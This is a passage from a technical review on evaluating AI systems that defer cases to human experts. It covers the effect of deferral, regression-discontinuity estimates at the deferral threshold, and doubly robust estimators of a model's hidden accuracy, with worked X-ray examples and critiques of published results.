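| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever a treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse than no treatment by the same rule. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which can't produce such a cycle.

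The example requires more than two possible outcomes. If every answer is either right or wrong, the share of cases helped minus the share harmed equals the difference in accuracy, so the doctor's rule always chooses the more accurate option. The problem could return if a hospital graded readings on a scale and compared several experts.

The harmed cases are probably most useful for improving the deferral rule. If the 20 X-rays have something in common, such as a type of implant that confuses the radiologist but not the model, the developer can change the rule to have the model read similar images itself. A rule that kept exactly those 20 and deferred the other 180 would raise the number of correct readings from 150 to 170 of the 200, and system accuracy from 91 to 93 percent. No real rule is likely to do that well on new patients, but the calculation shows the potential gain.

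### When deferring is worth its cost

Let *C* be the cost of one expert decision and *L* the loss from one error. Deferring *n*₁ cases costs *n*₁ × *C* and saves *n*₁ × *L* times the effect on the deferred. It therefore pays when

effect on the deferred > *C*/*L*.

If a radiologist's reading costs $20 and an error costs $500, the break-even effect is 4 points. The whole interval, 7 to 23 points, is above this, so the hospital can be fairly confident that deferring pays. If an error costs only $200, the break-even effect is 10 points. The estimate of 15 still favours deferring, but the interval includes effects too small to justify it. At the estimated effect, the hospital spends $4,000 on 200 readings and gets 30 more cases right, which is about $133 for each additional correct case.

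This calculation compares deferring all 200 images with deferring none. Deciding whether to defer slightly more or fewer images requires knowing the effect of deferral at the threshold.

Using a single value of *L* also means treating all errors as equally serious. Suppose the 50 errors that the radiologist corrected were false alarms and the 20 new errors were missed pneumonias. If a missed pneumonia is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, deferring did more harm than good, even though it raised accuracy by 15 points and even if the radiologist's time cost nothing. So it helps to measure the size of the harm as well as its frequency. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with sequences of decisions, defines both a harm rate and a harm value, the expected loss from choosing one action over another.

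Organisations may also give extra weight to errors they can be blamed for. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, give an invented example in which clinicians use a model to help detect cancer. If only the results of the diagnoses count, the aid raises a medical facility's expected utility from 0.18 to 0.40. They then add a large penalty for cancers that a clinician misses with the aid but would have found without it. They assume that later reviews uncover 80 percent of these misses, but only 1 percent of the cancers that the clinician found because of the aid. Expected utility falls to 0.15, below the level without the aid, and nearly all of the penalty comes from 1 percent of patients.

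In a deferring system that replaced a fully automated one, the corresponding cases are those that the model would have got right. The hospital can find these cases easily if it logs the model's answers. The log also records the larger number of cases that deferral corrected, and patients are better served if the hospital counts both.

### What the records can't show about the expert alone

All the effects so far use the model alone as the baseline. A hospital whose doctors used to read every X-ray needs to know how accurate they would have been on the 800 images the model now handles, but the doctors haven't read those.

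The radiologist read 150 images correctly. Her accuracy working alone would be 15 percent if she would have misread all of the 800 she did not read, and 95 percent if she would have read them all correctly. The records are consistent with any value in between, and adding more X-rays would not change that.

| Assumed accuracy of the expert on the 800 kept images | Expert alone, all 1,000 | System gain over the expert alone |
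|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 15 to 95% | −4 to +76 points |
| At least 75%, as on the deferred images | 75 to 95% | −4 to +16 points |
| 90%, as in the running example | 87% | +4 points |

The assumption in the second row is plausible if images that are easy for the model are also easy for people. It could fail because the deferral rule is meant to select images on which the expert does well compared with the model. Even if the assumption holds, the hospital doesn't know whether introducing the model made its diagnoses better or worse. That depends on whether the radiologist would have read more of the 800 kept images correctly than the model, which got 760 right. To find out, the hospital needs expert readings of at least some of those images.

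The same gap affects the study of harm. A hospital that used to rely on doctors would count a patient as harmed if the model misread an X-ray that a doctor would have read correctly. All such patients are among the kept cases, where the model made 40 errors, so the records can show only that at most 40 patients were harmed.

### Results on five datasets

Palomba and colleagues applied the method to seven deferring systems and five datasets. One dataset was synthetic, with 50,000 points built so that the expert was better in one region and the model in another. The four real datasets contained 10,000 everyday photographs (CIFAR-10H), 25,000 texts to check for hate speech or offensive language, 4,400 chest X-rays to check for airspace opacity, and 10,000 galaxies to classify as smooth or not (Galaxy Zoo). For these four, the study used stored labels from human annotators as the experts' answers.

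The simplest system deferred the cases where the model was least confident. Another, called compare confidence, trained a second model to predict whether the expert would be right. The remaining five took the expert's performance into account while training the model. The researchers tested each system on a fifth of the data, at nine target coverages from 10 to 90 percent and with every case deferred. The table gives results for the system they identified as most accurate on each dataset.

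| Dataset and system | Model alone | Expert alone | Effect on the deferred, 50% coverage | Effect on the deferred, 90% coverage | Highest system accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, asymmetric softmax | 68.9% | 77.2% | +40.6 | +40.2 | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10H, compare confidence | 93.9% | 95.8% | +7.3 | +27.7 | 97.8% |
| Hate speech, realizable surrogate | 87.8% | 90.8% | +9.1 | +29.5 | 93.0% |
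| X-rays, realizable surrogate | 83.2% | 87.1% | +14.0 | +17.9 | 90.2% |
| Galaxy Zoo, compare confidence | 84.3% | 74.3% | −4.5 | +9.6 | 85.6% |

The first four systems had positive effects at every coverage. Palomba and colleagues state that all of these effects are statistically significant, but their detailed results show that four do not meet their own strict criterion. These are the effects for CIFAR-10H and the X-rays when the system deferred all cases or aimed to defer 90 percent. The evidence that deferring helped is much stronger at higher coverages, where the systems deferred fewer cases.

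On all five datasets, the effect was larger at 90 percent coverage than under full deferral, because a system that defers few cases can defer only those where the expert has the greatest advantage. But the coverage with the largest effect is not necessarily the best. On the synthetic data, raising coverage from 40 to 90 percent increased the effect from 35.3 to 40.2 points but reduced the system gain from 21.1 to 4.3 points, because far fewer cases benefited.

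A large effect can also come from a poor model, as it did in the tests with redundant simulated experts. At 80 percent coverage on the X-rays, asymmetric softmax had an effect of 88.7 points, compared with 20.9 for the realizable surrogate. But its system accuracy was only 63.2 percent, compared with 87.0 percent for the surrogate, because its model was right on only about half of all the X-rays. Leaving every image to the experts would have given an accuracy of 87.1 percent. The effect on the deferred measures what the expert adds to a particular system, so it can't rank systems whose models differ.

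### Is the Galaxy Zoo effect zero?

In Galaxy Zoo, the "expert" was one volunteer chosen at random from the 30 who had classified each galaxy, and the majority view of the 30 counted as the truth. The model matched the majority view more often than a single volunteer did, so deferring everything lowered accuracy by 10 points. The compare-confidence system did better when it deferred selectively. The 6.8-point effect mentioned earlier was at 80 percent coverage (p ≈ 0.047), and at 90 percent the effect was 9.6 points (p ≈ 0.035).

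Neither effect is significant after the researchers' Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for multiple tests. The correction divides the usual 5 percent significance level by the number of tests, here 665, so only p-values below 0.000075 count as significant.

| Coverage | Estimated effect | Ordinary 95% interval | Interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +6.8 points | 0.1 to 13.5 | −7 to +20 |
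| 90% | +9.6 points | 0.7 to 18.5 | −8 to +28 |

At 80 percent coverage, an estimate had to reach about 13.5 points to be statistically significant, so the test would usually have missed a real and worthwhile effect of 8 points. Corliss, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The Most Difference in Means*, warn against reading a lack of significance as a lack of effect, and propose a separate statistic for showing that an effect is negligible. A study could conclude that deferring galaxies is useless only if its interval excluded every effect large enough to matter, and neither version of the interval does.

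The ordinary intervals probably overstate the evidence, however. The researchers focused on this system because it was the most accurate of seven, and the two coverages stand out among ten. Correcting for the ten coverages alone would lower the cut-off to 0.005, which neither result meets. The data are inconclusive. A test on more deferred galaxies could settle the question if the system and coverage were fixed in advance.

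### Does deferral help men more than women?

Palomba and colleagues also calculated the effect separately for male and female patients in the X-ray data. With the realizable surrogate at 80 percent coverage, deferring raised accuracy by 26.2 points for men and 14.5 points for women. Only the effect for men passed the strict correction, and the researchers concluded that the system benefits male patients but not female ones.

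The results support neither half of the contrast. The effect for women has a p-value of 0.005 and an ordinary 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so deferral probably did help them. One significant and one non-significant result also don't show that the two effects differ. *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis* (2010) criticises the same mistake in research on whether happiness spreads between spouses. The researchers reported an effect of 8 percent for spouses who lived together and none for those who lived apart, but the interval for those living apart, −18 to 31 percent, contained the whole interval for the others.

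An evaluator has to test the difference between the estimates for men and women directly. Here the difference is 11.7 points, with an interval of about −2 to +26 points (p ≈ 0.1), based on the standard errors implied by the p-values. Only a fifth of the roughly 880 test images were deferred, and those fewer than 200 images, split between men and women, are too few to measure the difference precisely.

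There are some reasons to investigate the difference between men and women further. The estimate for men was higher at all ten coverages, although the same images recur from one coverage to the next. At 90 percent coverage, the difference was 18.2 points, with a p-value of about 0.02 before correcting for the ten coverages examined. But with the one-vs-all system at 80 percent coverage, the effect was slightly larger for women (18.8 points) than for men (17.5 points).

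Each group's gain from the system as a whole is its deferral rate times its effect, so even a well-established difference in these effects would not show which group gains more. If a hospital's system deferred 10 percent of men's X-rays and 30 percent of women's, effects of 26.2 points for men and 14.5 for women would raise overall accuracy by 2.6 points for men and 4.4 for women. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* advises developers to examine which patients a system tends to defer, paying special attention to vulnerable groups, and to ask clinicians whether the pattern makes medical sense.

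## What can be learned at the deferral threshold

Sometimes an evaluator can't get the model's answers on the deferred cases. Running the model may be expensive, have side effects or disclose sensitive data, and an owner facing an outside audit may refuse to release answers that the system never issued. The evaluator then knows only how the model did on the cases it handled and how the expert did on the deferred ones. This is the second scenario Palomba and colleagues consider. It also applies to a hospital that has added a model to a process doctors used to run alone, because the doctors no longer read the X-rays the model handles.

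An auditor in this position should first ask the owner for the model's accuracy on all cases. The auditor can then subtract it from the system's accuracy and divide by the deferral rate to get the average effect of deferral on the deferred cases, without seeing the model's answers on individual images. The auditor has to trust the owner's figure, though, and the hospital has no equivalent figure for its doctors. Without such a figure, an evaluator can still estimate the effect at the deferral threshold.

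### Comparing cases on either side

Suppose the hospital's reject scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold κ is 0.60. An X-ray that scores 0.599 stays with the model, and one that scores 0.601 goes to the radiologist. Two such images should be about equally hard, so they differ mainly in who reads them. If the radiologist is right on 84 percent of images just above the threshold and the model on 80 percent of those just below it, deferring improves accuracy by about 4 points for images of this difficulty.

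Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced this method, called regression discontinuity, in 1960 to study whether public recognition helped students win scholarships. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) describes a medical example, a study by Goulden and colleagues of 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for suspected lung clots. Guidelines recommended a CT scan with contrast dye if the result was above a cutoff, and the researchers wanted to know whether the dye damaged the kidneys. Patients above the cutoff were about 60 years old on average and those below it about 50, so age would have confounded a comparison of the whole groups. The age difference was much smaller close to the cutoff, so comparing patients there reduced this confounding.

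Doctors did not always follow the guideline, which makes this a "fuzzy" design. In a "sharp" design, the threshold alone determines who gets the treatment, as in a standard deferring system. A deferring system becomes fuzzy if, for example, radiologists sometimes read images that the rule left with the model. The evaluator then divides the jump in accuracy by the jump in the share of cases that the expert decides. If that share rises from 10 to 90 percent at the threshold and accuracy rises by 3.2 points, deferring raises accuracy by 3.2/0.8 = 4 points for the images whose reader depended on the threshold. This calculation requires further assumptions, such as that crossing the threshold never moves an image from the expert to the model.

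### What the comparison assumes

Let *K* be the reject score of a case. The key assumption is continuity: the average potential outcomes, E[*T*(0) | *K* = *k*] and E[*T*(1) | *K* = *k*], do not jump at *k* = κ. In other words, the model's accuracy and the expert's accuracy may both change with the score, but neither may change abruptly at the threshold. Hahn, Todd and Van der Klaauw (2001) proved in *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects with a Regression-Discontinuity Design* that this is enough to identify the effect there, and Palomba and colleagues applied the result to deferring systems:

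(limit of E[*T* | *K* = *k*] as *k* falls to κ) − (limit of E[*T* | *K* = *k*] as *k* rises to κ) = E[*T*(1) − *T*(0) | *K* = κ].

The proof takes the limit of the average outcome from each side of the threshold κ. Above κ, the expert decides every case, so the observed outcome *T* is *T*(1), and by continuity its average approaches the expert's accuracy at κ. Below κ, the model decides, so *T* is *T*(0) and its average approaches the model's accuracy at κ. Subtracting the model's limit from the expert's gives the effect of deferring at κ.

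A deferring system violates positivity, the assumption that every case has some chance of going to the model and some chance of going to a human. Estimates at the threshold rely instead on continuity, the assumption that cases just above and just below it would have similar outcomes if the same decision-maker handled them. If the system defers X-rays that score above 0.60, the model never decides one that scores 0.601, but its results on X-rays that score 0.599 show how it would probably have done. Those results are little guide to X-rays that score 0.90, so the estimate applies only to cases at the threshold.

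The same estimate, with its sign reversed, applies to the hospital that used to rely on doctors. If deferring an image at the threshold to a doctor raises the chance of a correct reading by 4 percentage points, moving that image from the doctor to the model lowers the chance by the same amount.

### Fitting the lines and choosing the bandwidth

Very few images score almost exactly 0.60, so the evaluator has to use images with scores further from the threshold, where difficulty again differs between the two sides. Suppose that for every 0.01 increase in the score, the model's accuracy falls by 1 percentage point and the radiologist's falls by 0.6, and that the images' scores are evenly spread near the threshold.

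| Images included | Model, below the threshold | Expert, above the threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within 0.10 of κ | 85% | 81% | −4 points |
| Scores within 0.02 of κ | 81% | 83.4% | +2.4 points |
| Limit at κ | 80% | 84% | +4 points |

With the wider window, a comparison of averages even gets the sign wrong. Local linear regression corrects for the slopes. The evaluator fits one straight line to the results below the threshold and another to those above it, usually giving more weight to cases nearest the threshold, and extends both lines to κ. The estimate is the gap between the lines at κ. In this example both windows would give +4 on average, because the true relationships are straight lines.

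Real relationships are usually curved, so a straight line fits badly over a wide window and biases the estimate. A smaller bandwidth (the width of the window) reduces this bias but leaves fewer cases, which makes the estimate less precise. If the hospital has 80 X-rays on each side within 0.10 of the threshold, the 95 percent confidence interval is about plus or minus 23 points. Within 0.02, it has only 16 on each side, and the interval is more than plus or minus 50 points. To estimate a 4-point effect to within 4 points using the wider window, the hospital would need about 34,000 X-rays in total. With the model's answers on record, it could estimate the effect on deferred cases to within about 8 points from the same 1,000 X-rays.

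Palomba and colleagues used standard software that chooses the bandwidth from the data. Cattaneo and Titiunik recommend checking that the conclusion holds for other reasonable windows. They also describe an alternative called local randomization, which treats the side of the threshold a case falls on as random within a small window and compares the averages on the two sides. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) notes that this assumption is stronger than continuity. The assumption would be false for the X-rays scoring within 0.10 of κ, as the −4 in the table shows.

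### Which way to move the threshold

The effect at the threshold is useful mainly because it shows how accuracy would change if the threshold moved. Write *m*₀(*k*) and *m*₁(*k*) for the accuracy of the model and the expert on cases with score *k*, and *f*(*k*) for the density of cases at that score. System accuracy is

*A*(κ) = ∫ *m*₀(*k*) *f*(*k*) d*k* over scores below κ + ∫ *m*₁(*k*) *f*(*k*) d*k* over scores from κ upwards.

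Raising κ by a small amount *d* transfers the cases that score between κ and κ + *d* from the expert to the model. They make up a share *f*(κ) × *d* of all cases, and accuracy on them changes by *m*₀(κ) − *m*₁(κ), which is minus the effect at the threshold. Therefore

d*A*/dκ = −*f*(κ) × effect at the threshold.

If 8 of every 1,000 X-rays fall in each 0.01 of the score, raising κ from 0.60 to 0.61 sends 8 more images to the model and loses about 8 × 0.04 = 0.32 correct readings per 1,000. The density doesn't matter if the hospital measures the change in coverage instead of κ, because one extra percentage point of coverage always moves 1 percent of the cases to the model. The rate at which accuracy changes with coverage is therefore exactly minus the effect.

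If the effect is positive, the hospital should lower the threshold to defer more cases, and if it is negative, the hospital should raise the threshold to defer fewer. The effect is zero at the most accurate threshold, unless that threshold defers every case or none. It can also be zero at the least accurate threshold, so a threshold with zero effect is the best one only if the effect is negative for scores just below it and positive for scores just above it. This will be true if the reject score ranks cases well.

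Ghosh and Wager (2025) prove a general version of this formula in *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* and add the cost of treatment. Lowering the threshold slightly is worthwhile only if the effect there exceeds that cost, measured in the same units. With the earlier costs of $20 for a reading and $500 for an error, the break-even effect is 4 points, so the hospital already has the right threshold. If an error costs only $200, the break-even effect rises to 10 points, which is more than the effect at the threshold. The hospital should then defer fewer images, even though deferring all 200 is still better than deferring none.

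The slopes of the two lines indicate how far to move the threshold. In *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, Dong and Lewbel (2015) show that the difference between the slopes identifies how quickly the effect changes with the score. For the X-rays, the effect grows by 0.4 points for each 0.01 increase in the score, so it should reach zero at a score of 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would defer 80 more images per 1,000, with an average effect of 2 points, and yield only 1.6 more correct readings. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the radiologist's line stays straight over scores where she has read no images. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* uses the same kind of calculation, the area between two risk curves, to show the excess risk when doctors adopt a memorable cutoff instead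 of the best one.

All these calculations assume that moving the threshold changes only who decides. They would be wrong if a longer queue made the radiologist less accurate. The scores could also change. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) gives the example of students who study more or less depending on where the pass mark is. On a content platform, people who learned the threshold might reword their posts to stay below it. The estimated effect leaves out such reactions.

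### Why the largest effect per case is a poor target

Choosing the threshold that maximizes the average effect on the deferred cases usually defers too few of them. Suppose that a system is at its most accurate threshold, where the effect of deferral is zero, and that its average effect on the deferred cases is positive. Raising the threshold returns the cases closest to it to the model. Those cases have below-average effects, so the average for the remaining deferred cases rises, but the system also gives up cases on which the expert would have helped.

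The hate speech data show this clearly. These are the results for the realizable surrogate:

| Coverage | Effect on the deferred | System gain over the model alone | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +17.2 points | +5.2 points | 93.0% |
| 80% | +23.2 points | +4.5 points | 92.3% |
| 90% | +29.5 points | +3.0 points | 90.8% |

The effect is largest at 90 percent coverage, where the system is no more accurate than the experts working alone. On the synthetic data, Palomba and colleagues write that the effect rises to 41.7 points at 90 percent coverage, but their detailed results show that it stays at about 40 points from 50 percent coverage upwards. Either way, the effect is a poor guide to the best threshold, because system accuracy is highest at 40 percent coverage and falls to 73.2 percent at 90 percent coverage.

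In an appendix, Palomba and colleagues suggest choosing the coverage that maximises the effect of having the expert decide instead of the model. They also state there that the effect at the threshold should be close to zero when accuracy is at its highest. These two rules conflict, and an organisation that wants the most accurate system should follow the second. An organisation with limited expert time should lower the threshold until the effect there no longer justifies using more of that time, or until the experts have none left.

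### Threshold estimates on the five datasets

Palomba and colleagues estimated the effect at nine thresholds for each system. Their data include the accuracy at each coverage, so readers can check the estimates on the synthetic data. The last column below is the accuracy at 10 points lower coverage minus the accuracy at 10 points higher coverage, all divided by 0.2. This gives the average effect over the scores in between.

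| Coverage | System accuracy | Estimated effect at the threshold | Average effect nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.6% | −35.6 points | −34.0 points |
| 30% | 87.6% | −34.4 points | −27.0 points |
| 40% | 90.0% | −34.5 points | −8.0 points |
| 50% | 89.2% | +28.8 points | +23.5 points |
| 60% | 85.3% | +48.5 points | +39.0 points |

The estimates have the right sign at every threshold. An evaluator who had only these estimates would defer less at 20 percent coverage and more at 60, and would end up near the best threshold. The estimates at 40 and 50 percent coverage aren't statistically significant under the researchers' strict correction. The researchers present this as the expected result near the optimum, but the two estimates, −34.5 and +28.8, are not close to zero. The effect changes sign somewhere between these two thresholds, and the estimates are too imprecise to show where.

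The method did much worse on real data. For the most accurate system on each of the four real datasets, six of the 36 estimates pass the strict test. Five of these are negative effects for Galaxy Zoo, where the model was better than a single volunteer, and the sixth is an effect of +34.8 points for hate speech at 90 percent coverage. Palomba and colleagues suggest that the other 30 may have failed because the test sets are small or because the model and the expert are about equally accurate near many of the thresholds.

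Small samples are a problem for the X-rays, which have only about 880 test images. For the one-vs-all system at 30 percent coverage, the estimated effect is +72.6 points, with a p-value of 0.0004. Yet system accuracy was 89.1 percent at both 20 and 30 percent coverage and 90.0 percent at 40, which implies an average effect of about −5 points around that threshold. A hospital that relied on the threshold estimate would have moved its threshold in the wrong direction.

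### Tests of the continuity assumption

The evaluator can't check continuity directly, because that would require knowing the model's accuracy above the threshold and the expert's below it. But some patterns in the data can be evidence against continuity.

A common test looks for a jump in the density of scores at the threshold. If students just below a pass mark can get their papers regraded, there will be too few scores just below the mark and too many just above it, and the two groups will differ in other ways. This kind of manipulation is less likely in a deferring system because a computer calculates the reject score. Palomba and colleagues still found jumps at most thresholds in Galaxy Zoo, where the reject scores cluster around one value and a tiny change in score can go with an abrupt change in accuracy. Clustering also weakens the estimation method. *Optimized Regression Discontinuity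 Designs* (2017) warns that there is no compelling reason to expect local linear regression to work well when the score takes only discrete values. The X-ray data also failed the test at high coverages and around the most accurate thresholds, where a hospital would most want a reliable estimate. The hate speech data passed at every threshold.

The evaluator can also test whether features fixed before the decision, such as a patient's age, jump at the threshold. A jump would mean that the cases on the two sides are not alike. Palomba and colleagues recommend this test, but their experiments replaced the outcome with a simulated coin toss. A coin toss has no connection with the patient, so it would show no jump, apart from chance, even if every patient above the threshold were 20 years older than every patient below it. Their system passed, but that is not evidence that the cases are comparable.

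Placebo cutoffs are more informative. The evaluator tests a false threshold, where the same party decides on both sides, and checks that no effect appears. Palomba and colleagues tried one false threshold below each real one and one above. They found no significant effects for the everyday photographs, hate speech or X-rays, but several for Galaxy Zoo, and they advise caution about the Galaxy Zoo estimates. The direction of those estimates is probably still right, because system accuracy rises with coverage over the same range.

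Passing all these tests doesn't establish continuity. With few cases near the threshold, a test can easily miss a jump. Even in a huge sample with smoothly distributed scores and similar patients, the radiologist's accuracy could jump at exactly κ, for instance because she tries harder on images she knows the system has flagged. Something else may also change at the threshold. If the hospital retrieves a patient's earlier scans only for deferred images, the jump in accuracy combines the effects of the radiologist and the scans.

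### Scores that an earlier decision has changed

Researchers increasingly use this design to evaluate algorithms in operation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it can require organisations to collect extra data on past predicted scores. Another difficulty is that hospitals now calculate many risk scores repeatedly during a patient's stay.

*Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) examines the use of each patient's highest score to compare patients just above and below an alert threshold. The paper takes its question from a 2024 evaluation of an AI-enabled alert for deteriorating patients, which used the highest score, but it does not reassess that evaluation's findings. The highest score correctly shows whether a patient ever triggered an alert. However, an early alert changes the patient's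 care, which can change later scores and therefore which patients have a maximum just above the threshold. In one of Hait's examples, an alert lowers the later scores of half the patients and raises those of the other half. Treatment reduces the risk of a bad outcome by 4 points in this example, but the comparison at the threshold shows a 1-point increase.

The density test would not reveal this problem, because the upward and downward changes cancel and leave the density smooth. Narrower bandwidths don't help either. Using the first score instead of the highest recovers the true effect if early and late treatment work equally well. A hospital that rescored patients at every follow-up X-ray would face the same problem if it classified them by their highest reject score.

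Ghosh and Wager address repeated decisions by changing the estimand. They define it as the change in the total outcome over time if the threshold moved slightly, divided by the resulting change in the total number of treatments. They show that data collected under a single threshold can identify this ratio, even when past treatment affects later scores, and they demonstrate the method on simulated data from continuous glucose monitors. The ratio can still be used to judge whether treating slightly more often is worthwhile.

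### Using several thresholds

An organisation that uses different thresholds in different places can learn about more than one score. Suppose two hospitals use the same model, with thresholds of 0.60 and 0.70. For images that score between 0.60 and 0.70, the first hospital has results from its radiologist and the second has results from the model.

If the hospitals had similar patients, it would be enough to subtract the model's accuracy at the second hospital from the radiologist's accuracy at the first, using images with the same score. If their patients differ, the method in *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* by Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues (2018) may still work. Both hospitals leave images that score below 0.60 to the model, so its accuracy on those images can be compared directly. Suppose it is 3 points lower at the first hospital. The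 method assumes that this gap would stay the same at higher scores. If the model is right on 78 percent of the second hospital's images that score 0.65, it would be right on 75 percent of the first hospital's. The first hospital's radiologist is right on 81 percent of its images with that score, so deferring them to her raises accuracy by an estimated 6 points.

Assuming a constant gap is like the "common trends" assumption economists make when they compare changes over time in two regions. An evaluator can check whether the model's accuracy follows parallel lines at the two hospitals below 0.60, but not above it. The lines would diverge there if, for example, the hardest images at one hospital came mostly from portable machines and those at the other did not. Palomba and colleagues consider this a more convincing way to extend the threshold estimate than assuming that the effect is the same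 for every case or that the score no longer predicts accuracy once other features are known.

The results could help the first hospital choose a new threshold between 0.60 and 0.70. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) offers a cautious way to choose it. The method uses robust optimization and keeps the current threshold among the candidates, so under its assumptions the chosen threshold should perform at least as well as the current one. Neither method shows how the model would perform on images that score above 0.70, because both hospitals send all of those to a radiologist.

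## Random assignment and the model's hidden answers

Comparing cases at a threshold gives an evaluator little information about cases far from it, such as the hardest X-rays in the running example. The evaluator can learn about those cases if chance determines which of the model's answers are revealed. Choe and colleagues worked out how to use such answers by treating a model's abstentions as missing data. Their method suits an evaluator who can't run the model freely. In one of their examples, an image-recognition service has a free version that declines difficult images and a paid version that answers everything, and a customer wants to know how good the paid version is before buying it.

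### The counterfactual score and what identifies it

Let *S* be the score of the model's answer to a case, whether or not anyone sees that answer. If the score is correctness, *S* is the same as *T*(0). The counterfactual score is

ψ = E[*S*],

the average the model would earn if it could not abstain or defer. In the running example it is 88 percent. The score describes the model alone, so replacing the radiologist would not change it. An evaluator who knows it can still calculate the effect on the deferred from system accuracy and the deferral rate.

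Let *V* be 1 if the evaluator sees the model's answer and 0 if not, and let *q(x)* be the chance that the evaluator sees it for a case with features *x*. The counterfactual score is identifiable under two conditions.

One condition is that the scores are missing at random, which means that *S* and *V* are independent among cases with the same features. The model may hide its answers to blurred images more often than its answers to sharp ones, but among equally blurred images it must not hide wrong answers more often than right ones. Choe and colleagues prove that independent test data guarantee this. Once training is over, whether the model hides an answer depends only on the features and perhaps a random draw. Whether the answer is right depends on the features and the true finding, which the model is never given and which is unrelated to the random draw. Among X-rays with the same features,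 then, knowing that the model hid its answer does not help predict whether the answer was right.

The guarantee fails if the developer trained the model on the test cases, which can happen with a public dataset. A hospital can avoid this by testing on its own patients' images. The evaluator also needs the features the model used. If the hospital records only patients' ages and the model hides its answers for blurred images, two patients of the same age may not be comparable.

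The other condition is positivity: *q(x)* must be at least some ε above zero for every case. Let μ(*x*) be the average score of the visible answers for cases with features *x*. Then

E[μ(*X*)] = E[E[*S* | *V* = 1, *X*]] = E[E[*S* | *X*]] = E[*S*] = ψ.

Positivity ensures that μ(*x*) exists for every kind of case, and missingness at random justifies dropping *V* = 1. The left-hand side involves only visible answers, so we could estimate it precisely with enough data.

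Positivity is the much harder condition to meet. Under a standard deferral rule, *q(x)* = 0 for every image above the threshold, so the counterfactual score in the running example could be anywhere from 76 to 96 percent.

### Three estimators

Suppose the vendor of the hospital's model agrees to reveal each hidden answer with 20 percent probability. The hospital sees 40 of the 200 hidden answers, and 24 of them are right. Pooling all the visible answers gives an accuracy of (760 + 24)/840, or 93 percent, which is too high because the pool contains every easy image but only a fifth of the hard ones.

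The plug-in estimator fits a function μ̂ that predicts the score from the features, using the visible answers, and averages its predictions over all *n* cases:

(1/*n*) × Σ μ̂(*xᵢ*).

The estimate is only as accurate as the fitted function. The hospital has few visible answers to hard images, so a function that smooths over neighbouring cases may predict 70 percent accuracy there instead of 60. The estimate would then be (760 + 140)/1,000 = 90 percent.

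Inverse probability weighting makes each visible answer stand in for the hidden ones like it:

(1/*n*) × Σ *Vᵢ* × *Sᵢ* / *q̂(xᵢ)*.

Each revealed answer to a deferred image counts five times, since 1/0.2 = 5, and each answer to a kept image counts once. The estimate is (760 + 24 × 5)/1,000 = 88 percent. This method doesn't require predicting the scores, but the probabilities must be right. If an analyst had to estimate the chance of release and put it at 25 percent instead of 20, the weight would be 4 and the estimate would be 85.6 percent. Large weights also make the estimate noisy.

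The doubly robust estimator starts from the plug-in predictions and uses the weighted prediction errors to correct them:

(1/*n*) × Σ [μ̂(*xᵢ*) + *Vᵢ* × (*Sᵢ* − μ̂(*xᵢ*)) / *q̂(xᵢ)*].

If the fitted function predicts 70 percent accuracy on the hard images, 28 of the 40 revealed answers should be right, but only 24 are. The correction is 5 × (24 − 28) = −20 answers, which lowers the estimate from 90 to 88 percent.

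| What the analyst got wrong | Plug-in | Inverse probability | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy on hard images (70%, not 60%) | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Chance of release (25%, not 20%) | 88.0% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| Both | 90.0% | 85.6% | 88.4% |

The last row shows why the method is useful even when neither fitted function is exact. For cases with features *x*, the doubly robust formula gives on average μ̂ + (*q*/*q̂*)(μ − μ̂). Subtracting the true value μ leaves an error of

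(1 − *q*/*q̂*) × (μ̂ − μ).

This is the relative error in the probability times the error in the predicted score. On the deferred images it is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, and those images are a fifth of the total, which gives the 0.4 points in the table. In general, the bias is at most 1/ε times the typical error in *q̂* times the typical error in μ̂. If each fitted function is off by 0.1, the product of the errors is 0.01, which is no bigger than the ordinary sampling error with 10,000 cases. Analysts can therefore use flexible machine-learning methods whose errors shrink slowly as the sample grows. To avoid testing those methods on cases they have memorised, analysts fit both functions on one part of the data, apply them to another part, and rotate the parts (cross-fitting).

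If the hospital sets the chance of release, it knows *q* exactly. The first factor is then zero, so a poor prediction of the scores only makes the estimate less precise.

### Tests on simulated and real images

Choe and colleagues tested the three estimators on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They compared two classifiers on 2,000 points in a square, with 15 percent of the labels flipped at random. Each classifier abstained 80 percent of the time near its decision boundary and 20 percent of the time elsewhere. The better classifier had a counterfactual score of 0.86 and the worse one 0.74. Their selective scores were closer, at 0.86 and 0.81, because the worse classifier abstained on many of the points it would have misclassified.

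They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and counted how often a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference missed the true value. The interval should miss 5 percent of the time. The average width of the intervals is in brackets.

| Method for fitting the two functions | Plug-in | Inverse probability | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | 100% (0.00) | 76% (0.09) | 100% (0.04) |
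| Random forest | 64% (0.02) | 14% (0.13) | 5% (0.07) |
| Super learner (a blend of several methods) | 91% (0.01) | 3% (0.12) | 5% (0.06) |

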